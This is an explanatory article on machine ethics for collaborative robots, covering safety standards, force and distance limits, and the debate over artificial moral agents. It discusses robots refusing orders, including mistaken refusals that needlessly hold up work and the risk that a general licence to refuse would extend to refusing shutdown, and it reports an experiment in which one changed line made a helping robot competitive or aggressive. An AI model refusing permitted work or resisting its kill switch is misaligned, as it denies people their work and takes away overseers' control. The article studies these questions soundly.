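# Machine ethics for cooperation and collaboration robots: moral action, refusal and the kill switch

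## What are co-robots, and what does machine ethics ask about them?

Co-robots are robots built to work within reach of people. The name is short for cooperation and collaboration robots, and many people say "cobots" instead. Most are light mechanical arms that hold, place, screw or glue things in factories and warehouses; some help patients and residents in hospitals, care homes and private households. Machine ethics is the study and design of machines whose decisions take moral considerations into account. It is relevant to co-robots because an arm that shares a workbench with a person has to choose its movements, its speed and its response to orders from moment to moment, and a bad choice can injure somebody.

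Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin, professors at Northwestern University, invented the cobot in 1996, after General Motors had looked for robot-like equipment safe enough to work with people. Their first machines could not move under their own power, so they could not drive themselves into anybody. The worker pushed the load and a computer steered it. Later cobots had limited power of their own, so designers needed other ways to keep the people next to them safe.

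### Cooperation, collaboration and the missing fence

The prefix "co-" covers both cooperation and collaboration. Oliver Bendel, a professor of business informatics in Switzerland who also works on machine ethics, distinguishes the two in *Co-Robots und Co* (Netzwoche, 2017). In cooperation, the partners largely divide the labour but pursue a common goal, as when a robot sets components on a line and a person assembles them. In collaboration, they work together directly, and their activities interlock and build on each other, as when a robot holds a piece at the right angle for a welder. Bendel's lexicon entry *Kollaborationsroboter* (2017) describes cooperation as working step by step towards a common goal and collaboration as working hand in hand on a common task.

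The terms are used loosely, and the manufacturer Kuka has described the same arm, the LBR iiwa, as both cooperative and collaborative. *Co-Robots as Care Robots* (Bendel, Gasser and Siebenmann, 2020) also shifts the terms slightly, so that cooperation already means work on a common task and collaboration is a closer form of it. The distinction is still worth keeping for ethical purposes. If two partners merely divide the labour, either can usually stop without endangering the other, but if the robot is holding the thing that the person is working on, stopping is itself an intervention in the person's work.

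A conventional industrial robot is safe mainly because a cage keeps people away from it. A co-robot needs no cage because, according to Bendel and colleagues, its programming and design provide the protection. It is light and fairly slow, and standards set how much force it may apply and how much distance it must keep. Bendel's chapter on co-robots in Dornberger's collection *Business Information Systems and Technology 4.0* (2018) gives the two-armed YuMi as an example. Its manufacturer, ABB, says YuMi can stop within milliseconds when a collision with a human colleague is imminent. Workers can teach many co-robots a task by guiding the arm by hand. The robots' light build also limits their strength, and Bendel and colleagues put the load that one robot hand can lift at two or three kilos.

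The term "cobot" describes how a robot is used as much as the robot itself. Robot standards contain no official definition of a cobot, because whether people can safely stand next to a robot arm depends on its job. An arm that sorts foam chips will probably hurt nobody, but the same arm might if it were fitted with a blade.

Kuka's LBR iiwa, a seven-axis arm that helps to assemble dishwashers, is a typical industrial example. Bendel's example from care is Kinova's Jaco, an arm with a three-fingered hand that passes things to people with limited use of their arms or opens things for them. The settings differ more than the hardware does. In a factory, an arm usually stays in one place and often works with the same person for days. In a care home, patients and nurses come and go, touch is part of the job, and controls that suit a fitter may not suit a resident. In trials of a care robot called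 Lio, people in wheelchairs struggled to reach the part of the arm they had to press.

Manufacturers quickly added co-robots to their catalogues. In 2017, Bendel wrote in Netzwoche that every self-respecting robotics company offered one, and the Franka Emika arm cost about 10,000 euros, which small firms could afford. In most industrial installations, however, the person and the robot share a space but work independently or take turns. It is less common for both to move at once on the same part. In care and support, Bendel and colleagues still found mainly prototypes in 2020. Any count of co-robots also depends on the definition used, since the standards do not define the term.

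### The arm, the fitter and the supervisor

An invented case illustrates the ethical problem. A robot arm holds a 3 kg metal part 1.2 m above the floor while a fitter works on it, which is collaboration in Bendel's sense. A second worker reaches into the arm's space. The arm is programmed to slow down while anyone is that close, but a supervisor orders it not to.

The order is short and ordinary, and it comes from a person with authority over the work. Obeying it would quite possibly hurt nobody. But if the second worker's hand is in the wrong place, the arm hits it at full speed. The fitter, meanwhile, needs the part to stay where it is.

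Scientific American's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"* gives a similar example from a kitchen, where someone tells a robot standing behind a chef to lift a knife and walk forward. The command is simple, and it is dangerous only because of the circumstances, which the person giving it may not have noticed.

### What machine ethics covers

The supervisor's order raises two moral questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the supervisor was wrong to give it. This concerns human conduct, and the older fields of applied ethics deal with it. The second is whether the arm should comply, which is a question for machine ethics. According to Bendel (2019), in *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?*, the subject of machine ethics is morality in the machine. He finds the subject easy to define but notes that people keep misunderstanding it.

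Bendel's chapter *Co-Robots from an Ethical Perspective* (2017) distinguishes machine ethics from information ethics and business ethics. Information ethics covers questions such as whether a robot's sensors may record and evaluate how a fitter works. Business ethics includes the question of what happens to workers whose manual skills a machine can imitate. Both fields concern the moral conduct of people who make or use robots, while machine ethics concerns the robot's own decisions. Bendel also calls machine ethics a design discipline, because its practitioners conceive and build machines as well as reflect on them. The term "robot ethics" is less helpful because writers use it for both kinds of inquiry.

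A simple example of such design is Bendel's LADYBIRD, an animal-friendly robot vacuum cleaner. A fixed rule forbids it to kill ladybirds. The owner decides whether it may kill spiders, an option Bendel included because his students wanted it, though he considers the wish immoral. The vacuum cleaner can follow these rules without caring about insects. Some critics find the idea of a moral machine confused. Bendel compares them to critics of artificial intelligence, who long insisted that systems could not be intelligent and missed that researchers may be speaking metaphorically or about the future. He adds that a machine that behaved exactly like a moral person would still be a machine.

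A machine's morality is also a matter of degree. The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, and a machine can be more than one kind at once.

An ethical-impact agent is a machine whose operation helps or harms people, whether or not anyone intended it to. Moor's example is a date-comparing program with the millennium bug, which is useful until the end of 1999 and harmful afterwards, though its code does not change. Every co-robot is at least an ethical-impact agent, because it can save the fitter from strain and injury but can also take over some of the fitter's work.

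Implicit ethical agents are designed to avoid bad outcomes, but they do no moral reasoning. In the invented case, for example, the arm slows down when its sensor measures a distance below a threshold. If the sensor could not tell a person from a cardboard box, the arm would slow down for the box too.

An explicit ethical agent processes the situation in ethical terms and acts on the result. Such a robot arm would represent that a person is nearby, that the order would put that person at risk of injury, and that the supervisor has authority over the work. It would also have some principle for settling the conflict. It can be called an "artificial moral agent" because it selects its actions partly by moral criteria, but the term does not imply that it is conscious or responsible for what it does.

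Full ethical agents also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (having thoughts that are about something), which Moor ascribes to human beings. A co-robot of this kind would understand why a crushed hand matters and, whatever it did, could have decided differently. Nobody has built one. Bendel personally believes that machines cannot and will not develop self-consciousness, although he wants the research to go on. The practical dispute about co-robots is therefore whether to move from implicit to explicit ethical agents, so that an arm with good safety functions would also weigh what it is doing to people.

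### Four questions

Bendel's chapter does not settle that dispute. In the abstract, Bendel describes machine ethics as present only "at the margin", and most of the discussion is indeed about data protection, dependence on technology, jobs and a tax on robots. The machine-ethics passage in Dornberger is short. Co-robots can in principle be moral machines, Bendel writes, but at that time machine ethics had not yet taken them up. He then puts ten questions, "without the possibility of giving answers as yet". Four of them are fundamental:

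1. Should a co-robot be able to act morally?
2. Which morality should it follow: that of an individual or a society, or a model from normative ethics, such as deontology (which starts from duties), the ethics of consequences or the ethics of virtue?
3. Should it be able to refuse a worker's instructions, and if so, which ones should it follow, and why?
4. Does it need a kill switch, a mechanism that turns it off abruptly, and who or what may use the switch under what circumstances?

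A working group of the European Parliament had asked for a kill switch before Bendel wrote about one. His phrase "who or what" leaves room for another machine to hold the switch. Most of his remaining questions concern the robot's conduct at work. He asks, for example, whether it should put its human partner, the product, the company or the market first, whether it should take special care with clumsy or impaired colleagues, and whether it should report poor performance to their superiors.

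Bendel lists the questions separately, but the answer to one narrows the answers to the others. If a co-robot should not act morally and the arm stays an implicit agent, it has no moral framework to follow; the engineers settle the morality when they set the threshold and the speed. The arm also cannot refuse an order, if refusing means understanding the order and deliberately deciding not to carry it out. If the engineers gave the supervisor a way to turn off the slow-down, the arm speeds up when ordered to; otherwise, the order has no effect. The kill switch then matters more, because a person with a stop button has to handle whatever the engineers failed to foresee.

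If the arm should act morally, it needs an ethical framework, an account of what makes an action right. Saying that it should act "morally" doesn't settle the conflict between the supervisor and the second worker. The framework also determines which orders the arm refuses. Under a strict duty never to endanger anyone, it keeps the slow-down however small the risk. If it weighs consequences, it might comply when the hand is far enough away and the delay is costly. Anyone who wants a robot to refuse "the dangerous orders" has therefore already taken a position on the framework, perhaps without noticing. The robot also needs permission to act on its framework, because recognizing that an order is wrong protects nobody if the robot then obeys it.

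A robot's ability to refuse orders changes what people need from a kill switch. Bendel's chapter in Dornberger says autonomous systems decide wrongly because they follow unsuitable rules or misread the situation. Either can lead to a mistaken refusal. The arm might mistake a dangling glove for a hand, for example, and hold up the work unnecessarily. People therefore need to be able to override the refusal and make the robot carry out the order, or at least to shut the robot down. Shutting down the arm ends the refusal but doesn't get the part moved any sooner.

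A general permission to refuse orders is also a problem because it covers the order to switch off. If the arm may refuse any order it judges harmful, it may refuse to switch off, and nobody can rely on the kill switch. A dependable kill switch has to work regardless of the robot's moral judgement.

Yet that judgement could sometimes be right. The arm is holding 3 kg of metal in front of the fitter. If a loss of power makes the arm sink or the gripper open, a person who hits the switch to protect the second worker may injure the fitter instead. A robot without power is not always in a safe state, meaning one in which it endangers nobody. The design of the switch therefore depends partly on whether the arm should have any moral judgement of its own about how it stops.

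## How much do safety standards already decide?

Before any supervisor gives an order, engineers have settled much of what a robot arm will do near people, mostly by following safety standards. The main one for factories is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes in two parts. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 is for the integrator, the firm that combines the arm, gripper, workpieces and program into a working installation. The 2011 edition named four ways for people and robots to share a space but explained them only briefly, so in 2016 ISO added a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, with limits on speed, force and pressure. New editions of both parts appeared in 2025.

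Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the old and new texts and concluded that Part 2 had completely incorporated ISO/TS 15066. Part 2 itself, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), uses the more cautious phrase "most of the requirements". The formula for how far a robot must stay from people is now in a binding annex. The limits on force and pressure are in an annex that is only informative, although the binding text refers to it and requires integrators to measure contacts. The standard as a whole is voluntary, but firms can use the European version, reproduced in BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), as one way to show that they meet machinery law.

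The new edition also drops the terms "collaborative robot" and "collaborative operation". It uses "collaborative" only for applications, which include the workpiece and the program as well as the arm. The American version also discourages the word "cobot", according to the trade site Rocking Robots. Both changes follow from the fact that an arm's safety depends on what it is used for.

### Keeping a distance

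ISO/TS 15066 listed four methods of collaborative operation. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot halts when a person enters its space. In hand guiding, a person leads the arm by hand. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from people to stop in time, and power and force limiting allows only mild contact. The 2025 edition has separate clauses on hand guiding, separation monitoring and force limiting for collaborative applications, and it treats the monitored standstill as a general safety function.

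Hand guiding leaves little for the robot to decide. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) shows that the other two methods both work as caps on the robot's speed.

With separation monitoring, the robot may move only as long as it could still stop before reaching anyone. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe observer systems outside the robot that provide this function. The system compares the actual distance with a minimum:

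*minimum distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + allowances*

The person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes. The robot continues at its old speed until it starts to brake, and then covers its braking distance. There are also allowances for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the default is 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

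Suppose the arm moves towards a person at 1.0 m/s. It takes 0.1 s to react and another 0.3 s to stop, travelling 0.15 m while braking, and the allowances add up to 0.20 m. The last column of the table assumes half the speed and the same deceleration, which shortens the stopping time to 0.15 s.

| | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.64 m | 0.40 m |
| Arm's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
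| Braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Minimum distance | 1.09 m | 0.69 m |

With these illustrative numbers, the arm may keep moving at half speed when the second worker is 0.8 m away, but at full speed it has to stop. Following the supervisor's order to skip the slow-down would therefore save no time as long as separation monitoring works. The safety system would trigger a protective stop, which needs no human command, and everybody would have to wait.

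*Safe physical HRI* (2019) points out that the formula applies to all personnel in the workspace, so it covers the second worker as well as the fitter. But it is nearly useless for the fitter, who has both hands on the part and therefore no separation from the robot. A distance rule alone would never let the arm turn the part, so the installation needs hand guiding or force limits for that step.

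The result also depends heavily on what the integrator enters. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) applies the formula to the UR10e, a commercial arm, at 5 m/s and gets 0.236 m, leaving out the allowances for the person's reach and position. The calculation assumes a stopping time of 100 ms and a braking distance of 50 mm. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s to a stop in 100 ms travels 250 mm, which would raise the result to about 0.44 m.

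### Limiting the force of a contact

Power and force limiting is based on the assumption that the robot will sometimes touch somebody. The standards distinguish between clamping, where the body part is trapped, and a bump, after which it can recoil. They set a force limit and a pressure limit for each of 29 body regions, and a contact that exceeds either limit fails.

In ISO/TS 15066, the force limit for a clamped hand or finger is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg. The limit is 110 newtons for the abdomen and 65 newtons for the face. For a brief bump to the hand, it is 280 newtons, twice the limit for clamping. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition kept the old values.

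A force limit becomes a speed limit through the energy of the collision. If the body part behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*, compressing it until it pushes back with force *F* takes an energy of *F*²/2*k*. The robot must not transfer more than that, so its highest permissible speed is

*v* = *F* / √(*k* × *m*)

where *m* combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part (their product divided by their sum). DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, gives a stiffness of 75 N/mm for the hand. With illustrative masses of 0.6 kg for the hand and 10 kg for the arm and its load, a free hand can take a bump at about 1.4 m/s before the force reaches 280 newtons. If the hand is resting against a fixture and cannot recoil, it absorbs all of the arm's energy, and the permissible speed drops to about 0.3 m/s. An arm moving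 at 1.0 m/s is within the limit in one case and three times too fast in the other. The supervisor's order is the same in both.

The metal part adds to the problem. In its guide, DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for this kind of collaboration, because their inertia normally pushes the contact over the limits and sharp edges concentrate the pressure. DGUV also tells integrators to lay out the workplace so that contact with the head is ruled out. The part is 1.2 m above the floor, which is chest height for most standing adults but head height for somebody bending down to pick up a dropped screw. DGUV lists picking up fallen parts among the situations to expect.

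### Pain as the limit

The limits mark the onset of pain, which DGUV's research institute measured with the medical faculty of the University of Mainz. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes how the researchers slowly pressed a small, angular plunger against the body. The 100 test subjects, whom DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) calls representative, pushed a button when it began to hurt, while instruments recorded the force and the distribution of pressure. Those drafting the standards then selected values from the range of results. Unless they chose the lowest reading for each spot, some of the subjects felt pain below the current limit.

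DGUV's publications disagree about how much of the table comes from these tests. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* credits the Mainz project with both the force and pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066. The final report of a later project, which DGUV also funded, describes the existing limits as preliminary figures that came from a literature survey and had not been verified on human subjects. The most likely explanation is that the pressure limits came from Mainz and the force limits from older literature, since the 2015 data sheet mentions only pressure values.

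There was even less evidence for bumps. Researchers at Fraunhofer IFF (2019) searched the literature and found only a few suitable studies of impacts. ISO/TS 15066 derives its limits for bumps by multiplying the clamping values by a scaling factor. In the later project, the researchers tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and an algometer, a device that measures the pressure at which a person feels pain, and calculated new limits for all 29 body regions. If the 2025 edition did keep the old values, integrators are still using figures that the researchers meant to replace.

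Better measurements would improve the table, but they could not show that the onset of pain is the right limit. Choosing that limit is a moral judgement about how much discomfort workers should put up with for the sake of production. It means that a robot may bump into people at work, even repeatedly, provided it doesn't hurt. A committee could have prohibited all contact, which would have ruled out force limiting and most of what the fitter does with the arm. It could also have set the limit at injury, which would have let robots move faster but allowed blows that hurt without doing damage.

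ISO/TC 299 prepared the 2025 edition with a European counterpart committee. ISO says that manufacturers, integrators and safety bodies could take part in the drafting, as could users and employees, for instance through trade unions. The fitter has probably never heard of ISO/TC 299, but the arm, an implicit ethical agent in Moor's terms, applies the committee's judgement in every movement.

### What the standards leave open

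A robot can harm people without touching them. Callari, Oostveen and colleagues (2023), in *Where Are We At?*, reviewed the ethical literature on people working with robots and found concerns about anxiety, burnout and the use of robot data to monitor performance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* counts threatening movements as a possible cause of psychological harm. An arm can swing towards the fitter all day and still satisfy the separation formula, as long as it always stops in time. The 2025 edition does not even cover noise.

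The limits also restrict what may happen to each person regardless of who bears the risks and who benefits. If the arm speeds up, the second worker bears the extra risk, while the company gains the time and the fitter perhaps gets home earlier. Contact at the 140-newton limit also affects an arthritic hand differently from a healthy one. DGUV mentions the operator's state of health and lists the presence of another person as a particular hazard of these workplaces. It suggests keeping third persons out or admitting them only under supervision, but in the invented case the supervisor wants the slow-down removed.

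The standard addresses conflicting orders with rules about control stations, such as the rule that local control has priority over remote control. This helps when somebody in an office tries to move an arm that a fitter is operating, but not when the fitter says "hold still" and the supervisor, at the same panel, says "move". The standard's table of contents also lists no clause on whom a robot should help first when two people need it.

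The largest gap is outside the factory. Part 2 does not cover healthcare, aids for physically impaired people or service robots that the public can approach, and it assumes that everyone near the robot is a working adult. Care robots such as Lio and Jaco therefore come under other rules, although the people around them are often frailer than factory workers and less able to move out of the way.

### Is good safety engineering enough?

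For a factory arm, one could still conclude that machine ethics has little to add. Callari and colleagues describe a school of thought that regards robots as mere machines, however sophisticated, and the ethics of robots as a branch of engineering ethics. The standards support this view well. People decide in advance how much force and how little distance are acceptable. Engineers turn those decisions into limits, test them and lock them in, and the robot then stays within them every time, whoever is nearby. A robot that reasoned about harm could reason badly, and engineers can't test its judgement with a force gauge as they can test a force limit.

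The argument works well for the supervisor's order, because the arm doesn't have to judge the supervisor whether the slow-down is a safety function or an ordinary line in the program. If it is a safety function, the 2025 edition requires protection against unauthorized changes, so an order shouldn't be able to switch it off. If it is an ordinary line, the supervisor can remove it, but the integrator was not allowed to count on it. DGUV excludes such programmed limits from the contact measurements, so whoever takes the measurements must either switch them off or assume the worst case. The installation should then be within the contact limits even at full speed.

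That holds only if the supervisor lacks the authority to change the safety settings. Passwords and checksums stop an intruder or an impatient colleague, but a supervisor with the right access can alter the slow-down for a bad reason and still pass the software's checks. Somebody then has to notice the change and measure the contacts again, as DGUV expects after a change of program. Until that happens, the arm would run with the new settings.

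A small change makes the case harder for the engineering view. Suppose the second worker is reaching in because the part has pinned the fitter's hand against a fixture. Separation monitoring stops the arm and holds it still while the helper is close, which is usually right but now keeps the hand trapped. A sensor that measures only distance cannot distinguish a rescuer from a careless colleague. DGUV requires a means of freeing someone who is clamped, such as a switch that releases the brakes. But an arm with its brakes released may sag under 3 kg of metal, so somebody has to judge quickly whether releasing them will free the hand or crush it.

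A defender of the engineering view can fairly answer that this judgement belongs to the helper, and that the integrator can always add a rule for pinned hands. Every case that somebody foresees can become another rule, so whether the robot needs moral reasoning depends on how many cases nobody foresees. There may be very few in an assembly cell with two trained adults, and there will probably be more in a care home.

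## Should a robot that works beside people act morally?

Proponents of moral robots argue mainly from the cases that engineers fail to foresee. They say that robots working among people will get into situations in which somebody's safety or wishes are at stake, and that designers cannot anticipate all of these situations. They expect a robot that can weigh what is at stake to do less harm in them than one that can't. They conclude that engineers should build artificial moral agents.

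Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen (*Moral Machines*, 2009) are among the best-known advocates of building artificial moral agents, which they have called necessary and, "in a weak sense, inevitable". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examined the reasons machine ethicists usually give and found none of them good enough. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics. Formosa and Ryan answered their objections one by one in *Making Moral Machines*. Eight machine ethicists and commentators also replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), although some of them sided with the critics on important points.

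Ethicists in general are no closer to agreement. TU Delft's *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents* reports a survey that asked them whether and how artificial moral agents should be developed, whether such agents have moral agency, and what role they will play in society. According to its supplement, the participants had published papers on ethics and completed an anonymous questionnaire of about 20 minutes. The survey found five main perspectives, including that machine ethics is the way forward, that verified safe behaviour is enough, and that machines cannot moralize at all. One statement scored 4 in one perspective and −4 in another. The method groups people by how they rank the same statements, so it identifies viewpoints but does not show how many ethicists hold each one.

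### Do co-robots make moral decisions?

Malle and Scheutz (2014) hold in *Moral Competence in Social Robots* that a robot must have moral competence if it collaborates with people, looks after them or helps them, as every co-robot does. Scheutz later supported this by arguing that any ordinary situation can become morally charged, because whatever the robot does or fails to do may harm somebody.

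Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think Scheutz's argument applies to too many machines. Industrial robots would have to become moral agents as well, and if harm includes the misuse of personal data, so would every phone, fridge and kettle with an internet connection. They distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, and its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their technical example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack. Lives depend on the estimate, but the human operator decides what to do.

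Fabio Fossa, one of the eight respondents, replies that Corti has no moral role only because it doesn't do the whole job. He argues that when a task requires moral judgement from a person, a machine that takes over the whole task without supervision takes over the moral part too, whether or not its designers have thought about it. People can forbid such delegation or build machines that freeze whenever a moral question comes up, though Fossa expects such machines to sell badly.

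Holding a metal part at the right height requires no moral judgement. Deciding whether to drop the slow-down does require it, but if the slow-down is a protected safety function, people made that decision before the arm was switched on. Freezing is also a more reasonable option for a factory arm than Fossa suggests, because a protective stop is a kind of freezing and factories accept it every day. But freezing fails when, for example, the part has pinned the fitter's hand.

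Fossa gives a better example from care work. He imagines a robot that feeds a patient whose illness has weakened her body but not her judgement. She decides to stop eating, but the robot keeps feeding her, gently and without physically injuring her. Most people would say that something has gone badly wrong, even though there has been no safety failure.

Formosa and Ryan accept that the kettle doesn't need ethics, and neither does the toaster. Their claim is that some machines do, and they describe three kinds of case in which safety may not be enough:

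- The robot's inaction would allow harm, as when somebody needs rescuing.
- The robot has to weigh one person's safety against another's.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a competent adult refuses medicine.

They also require that handing the decision to a person be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate, a condition that matters a great deal for co-robots. In the assembly cell, a pinned hand is a rescue case, and the fitter and the second worker may have competing claims to safety, but people within arm's reach can make the decision if they have the controls to carry it out. Similarly, a resident who refuses her tablets can usually wait for a nurse. The condition is more likely to be met when a robot finds someone on the floor at night and the only nurse is at the other end of the building.

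### Can designers foresee the situations?

Allen, Wallach and a colleague argued in 2006 that machines would increasingly need "ethical subroutines" as they became more sophisticated and worked in more varied surroundings. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people can restrict the surroundings instead. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, cannot predict its next move, but nobody worries about this because the program can only place stones on a board.

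Robbins later developed this idea under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher works inside a closed box, so it avoids most of the problems a humanoid robot would have at a sink, such as hitting somebody with its elbow. Formosa and Ryan object that enclosing a machine can do more harm than it prevents. If driverless cars were confined to special zones, people elsewhere would still be at risk from human drivers, and a person or an animal could still get into the zone.

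The dispute is especially relevant to co-robots, because the cage around a conventional industrial robot is an envelope and co-robots are meant to work without a cage. An integrator can still create a partial envelope by fixing the arm to one bench, giving it one task and keeping third parties out, as DGUV recommends, but a second worker who reaches in breaches it. A care robot that drives along corridors and into bedrooms has almost no envelope.

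Even without a cage, a robot with a narrow task needs few moral rules. Alejandro Rosas, another respondent, compares such robots to cash machines. The programmer thinks about honesty, and the machine only has to get the facts right and follow rules of the form "if the facts are *p*, do *x*". Rosas considered this sufficient for the healthcare robots of 2019. He expects robots to need their own moral reasoning once they can learn about any subject and move around freely, because they will then keep discovering new ways to affect people.

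Alan Winfield, who builds experimental ethical robots, rejects the argument from complexity. He says all robots are more or less unpredictable in the real world because the world itself is unpredictable, especially with people in it. He also thinks moral robots would need tougher verification than ordinary ones. Ben Byford, by contrast, thinks that a robot with only safety features may do nothing when it meets a situation its code doesn't cover, and that moral reasoning could produce a more useful response.

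Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also find it inconsistent to ask the public to trust robots while arguing that robots need ethics because nobody can predict them. Susan and Michael Anderson, who have developed ethical decision procedures for care robots, answer that a single learned principle can govern everything the robot does, even in situations nobody anticipated. They report seeing this in their own projects.

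A robot can apply a moral principle only to facts it has recognized. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) recounts the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the street. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object, and its designers had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Advocates of moral machines have exactly this kind of failure of foresight in mind, but the car needed to recognize that a person was in the road, not to have a theory of the value of life.

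Moral reasoning is more promising when the robot knows the individual facts but nobody has written a rule for their combination. The pinned hand would be an example if the robot arm could recognize a rescuer. Neither side has counted how often such combinations occur in real installations.

### Would moral reasoning reduce harm?

People have always made dangerous machines safer by adding guards, sensors and warnings, or by keeping them away from certain places. Lifts have door sensors, lawn mowers have blade guards, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that if the aim is to prevent harm, people want safe robots and should call them "safe". The word "moral" adds only the misleading suggestion that the robot cares about its user.

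The Andersons reply that ethics means taking the best available action, which involves more than avoiding harm and sometimes requires causing it. A robot looking after a small child might rightly push him over to stop him from running in front of a car. They agree with the critics that it is wrong to make vulnerable people believe that a robot has feelings for them.

Adam Poulsen proposes a compromise in which the robot is first made safe by design, and its moral decisions may never override its safety functions. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering, because independence matters to people. If the user is about to hit something, the chair locks the controls and drives itself again. Poulsen hopes that such attention to a person's values would prevent psychological harm. In his study with 102 participants, a care robot that adapted to individual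 users' values was acceptable and usable. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the robot reduced harm.

If safety functions always take priority, moral reasoning can only choose among the actions they already permit. It can make a wheelchair more considerate, but it cannot move the arm off the fitter's hand while separation monitoring is holding the arm still. Reversing the order would let the robot act in the rescue case, but also whenever it mistook another situation for a rescue. Poulsen's order is the better choice for a machine that can break bones, though it gives up part of the original argument, which was that moral reasoning would help in such emergencies.

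Another question is whether a machine can be competent at moral reasoning at all. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, reviewed attempts to build such machines and found that the working systems could make "ethical" decisions only in very specific scenarios, such as whether to keep reminding a patient to take medicine. In Bertram Malle's account, moral competence requires much more, including a moral vocabulary, a system of norms, and the ability to judge violations, decide on actions and explain those judgements to others. Sharkey notes that Malle has analysed these requirements but has not built a robot that meets them.

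Part of Sharkey's criticism is out of date, because large language models can now discuss moral situations of almost any kind, which none of the systems in her review could do. Her other doubt does not depend on the state of technology. She draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the biology of attachment. In Churchland's account, mammals feel pain and anxiety when they or their young are in danger, and they extend this concern to others. A robot without a living body has no welfare of its own to care about, so Sharkey asks how it could extend that care to anyone else. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom she also discusses, doubts that morality needs empathy but thinks it needs emotions.

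The Andersons consider a robot's lack of feelings an advantage. People often behave badly because their feelings carry them away, so the Andersons prefer a robot that follows a principle. It must be able to recognize the feelings of the people around it but should have none itself. Erica Neely adds that the main ethical theories do not require an agent to feel anything. Both replies work if people only want the robot to make good decisions, but they don't answer Sharkey's point if people also want it to understand why those decisions are good.

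Sharkey recommends keeping robots out of situations that demand moral competence. The usual objection is that there are too few human carers. The Andersons raise it, and they prefer a well-behaved robot to no help for somebody who wants to stay at home. But a shortage of carers is a reason to automate some of their work, not necessarily the part that requires judgement. A robot that carries linen and fetches meals would give nurses more time for a resident who has stopped eating. Formosa and Ryan, who support moral machines, also warn against handing over too much care work, because people lose moral skills that they no longer practise.

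Even if the competence problem were solved, it would be hard to establish that a moral robot does less harm, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good decision. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that machines could be better moral reasoners than people only if there were a standard of moral truth to judge them by. Formosa and Ryan think a weaker claim is enough. They argue that a driver in an emergency acts on instinct, while a fast machine has time to take moral considerations into account, and that it is better to consider them than not to. This seems right, but considering the right things doesn't guarantee a good result.

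The available tests do not settle the matter either. LaCroix criticizes researchers who use moral dilemmas as benchmarks. The best-known data come from the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game in which people chose whom a driverless car should spare. It collected nearly 40 million data points. A machine that scores well on such data agrees with the average player. LaCroix argues that such a score measures opinion, and that philosophers never designed dilemmas to have correct answers. The criticism also weakens arguments that rely heavily on crash dilemmas, such as Formosa and Ryan's, although a car may still have to do something when such a crash occurs.

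In 2019, Winfield wrote that robots with explicit ethics existed only as a handful of laboratory prototypes, so there was no field evidence to answer these doubts. The claim that moral reasoning reduces harm is therefore a plausible hypothesis, much less certain than the claim that a door sensor prevents crushed fingers.

### What one line of code can do

Winfield has also helped produce evidence against his own field. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) changed a single line of a robot's program and turned it from one that helped people into one that competed with them or worked against them.

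The experiment imitated a shell game, in which a player must guess which cup hides a ball. In an arena of 3 by 2.5 m, the researchers marked two positions as response buttons, one right and one wrong. They used two 60 cm humanoid Nao robots. One stood in for the human player and walked towards a button without knowing whether it was the right one. The other knew the answer and could go to either button, point to either button, or do nothing.

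About once a second, a program called the Ethical Layer went through these five options. It inferred from the player's direction which button the player was heading for, simulated what would happen under each option, and gave each outcome a score. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), an earlier version of the paper, gives the formula:

*q* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the distance in metres between the wrong button and where the player or the robot ends up. Standing on the wrong button gives a score of about 0.08, while ending up a metre away gives almost 1. The program scored the player and the robot separately, and the line the researchers changed determined which score counted.

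| Version | The robot maximizes | Player heads for the right button | Player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | the player's score | It does nothing | It points to the right button, and the player turns round |
| Competitive | its own score | It goes to the right button and blocks the player | It goes to the right button and lets the player lose |
| Aggressive | the player's score with a minus sign | It points to the wrong button, and the player turns round | It does nothing |

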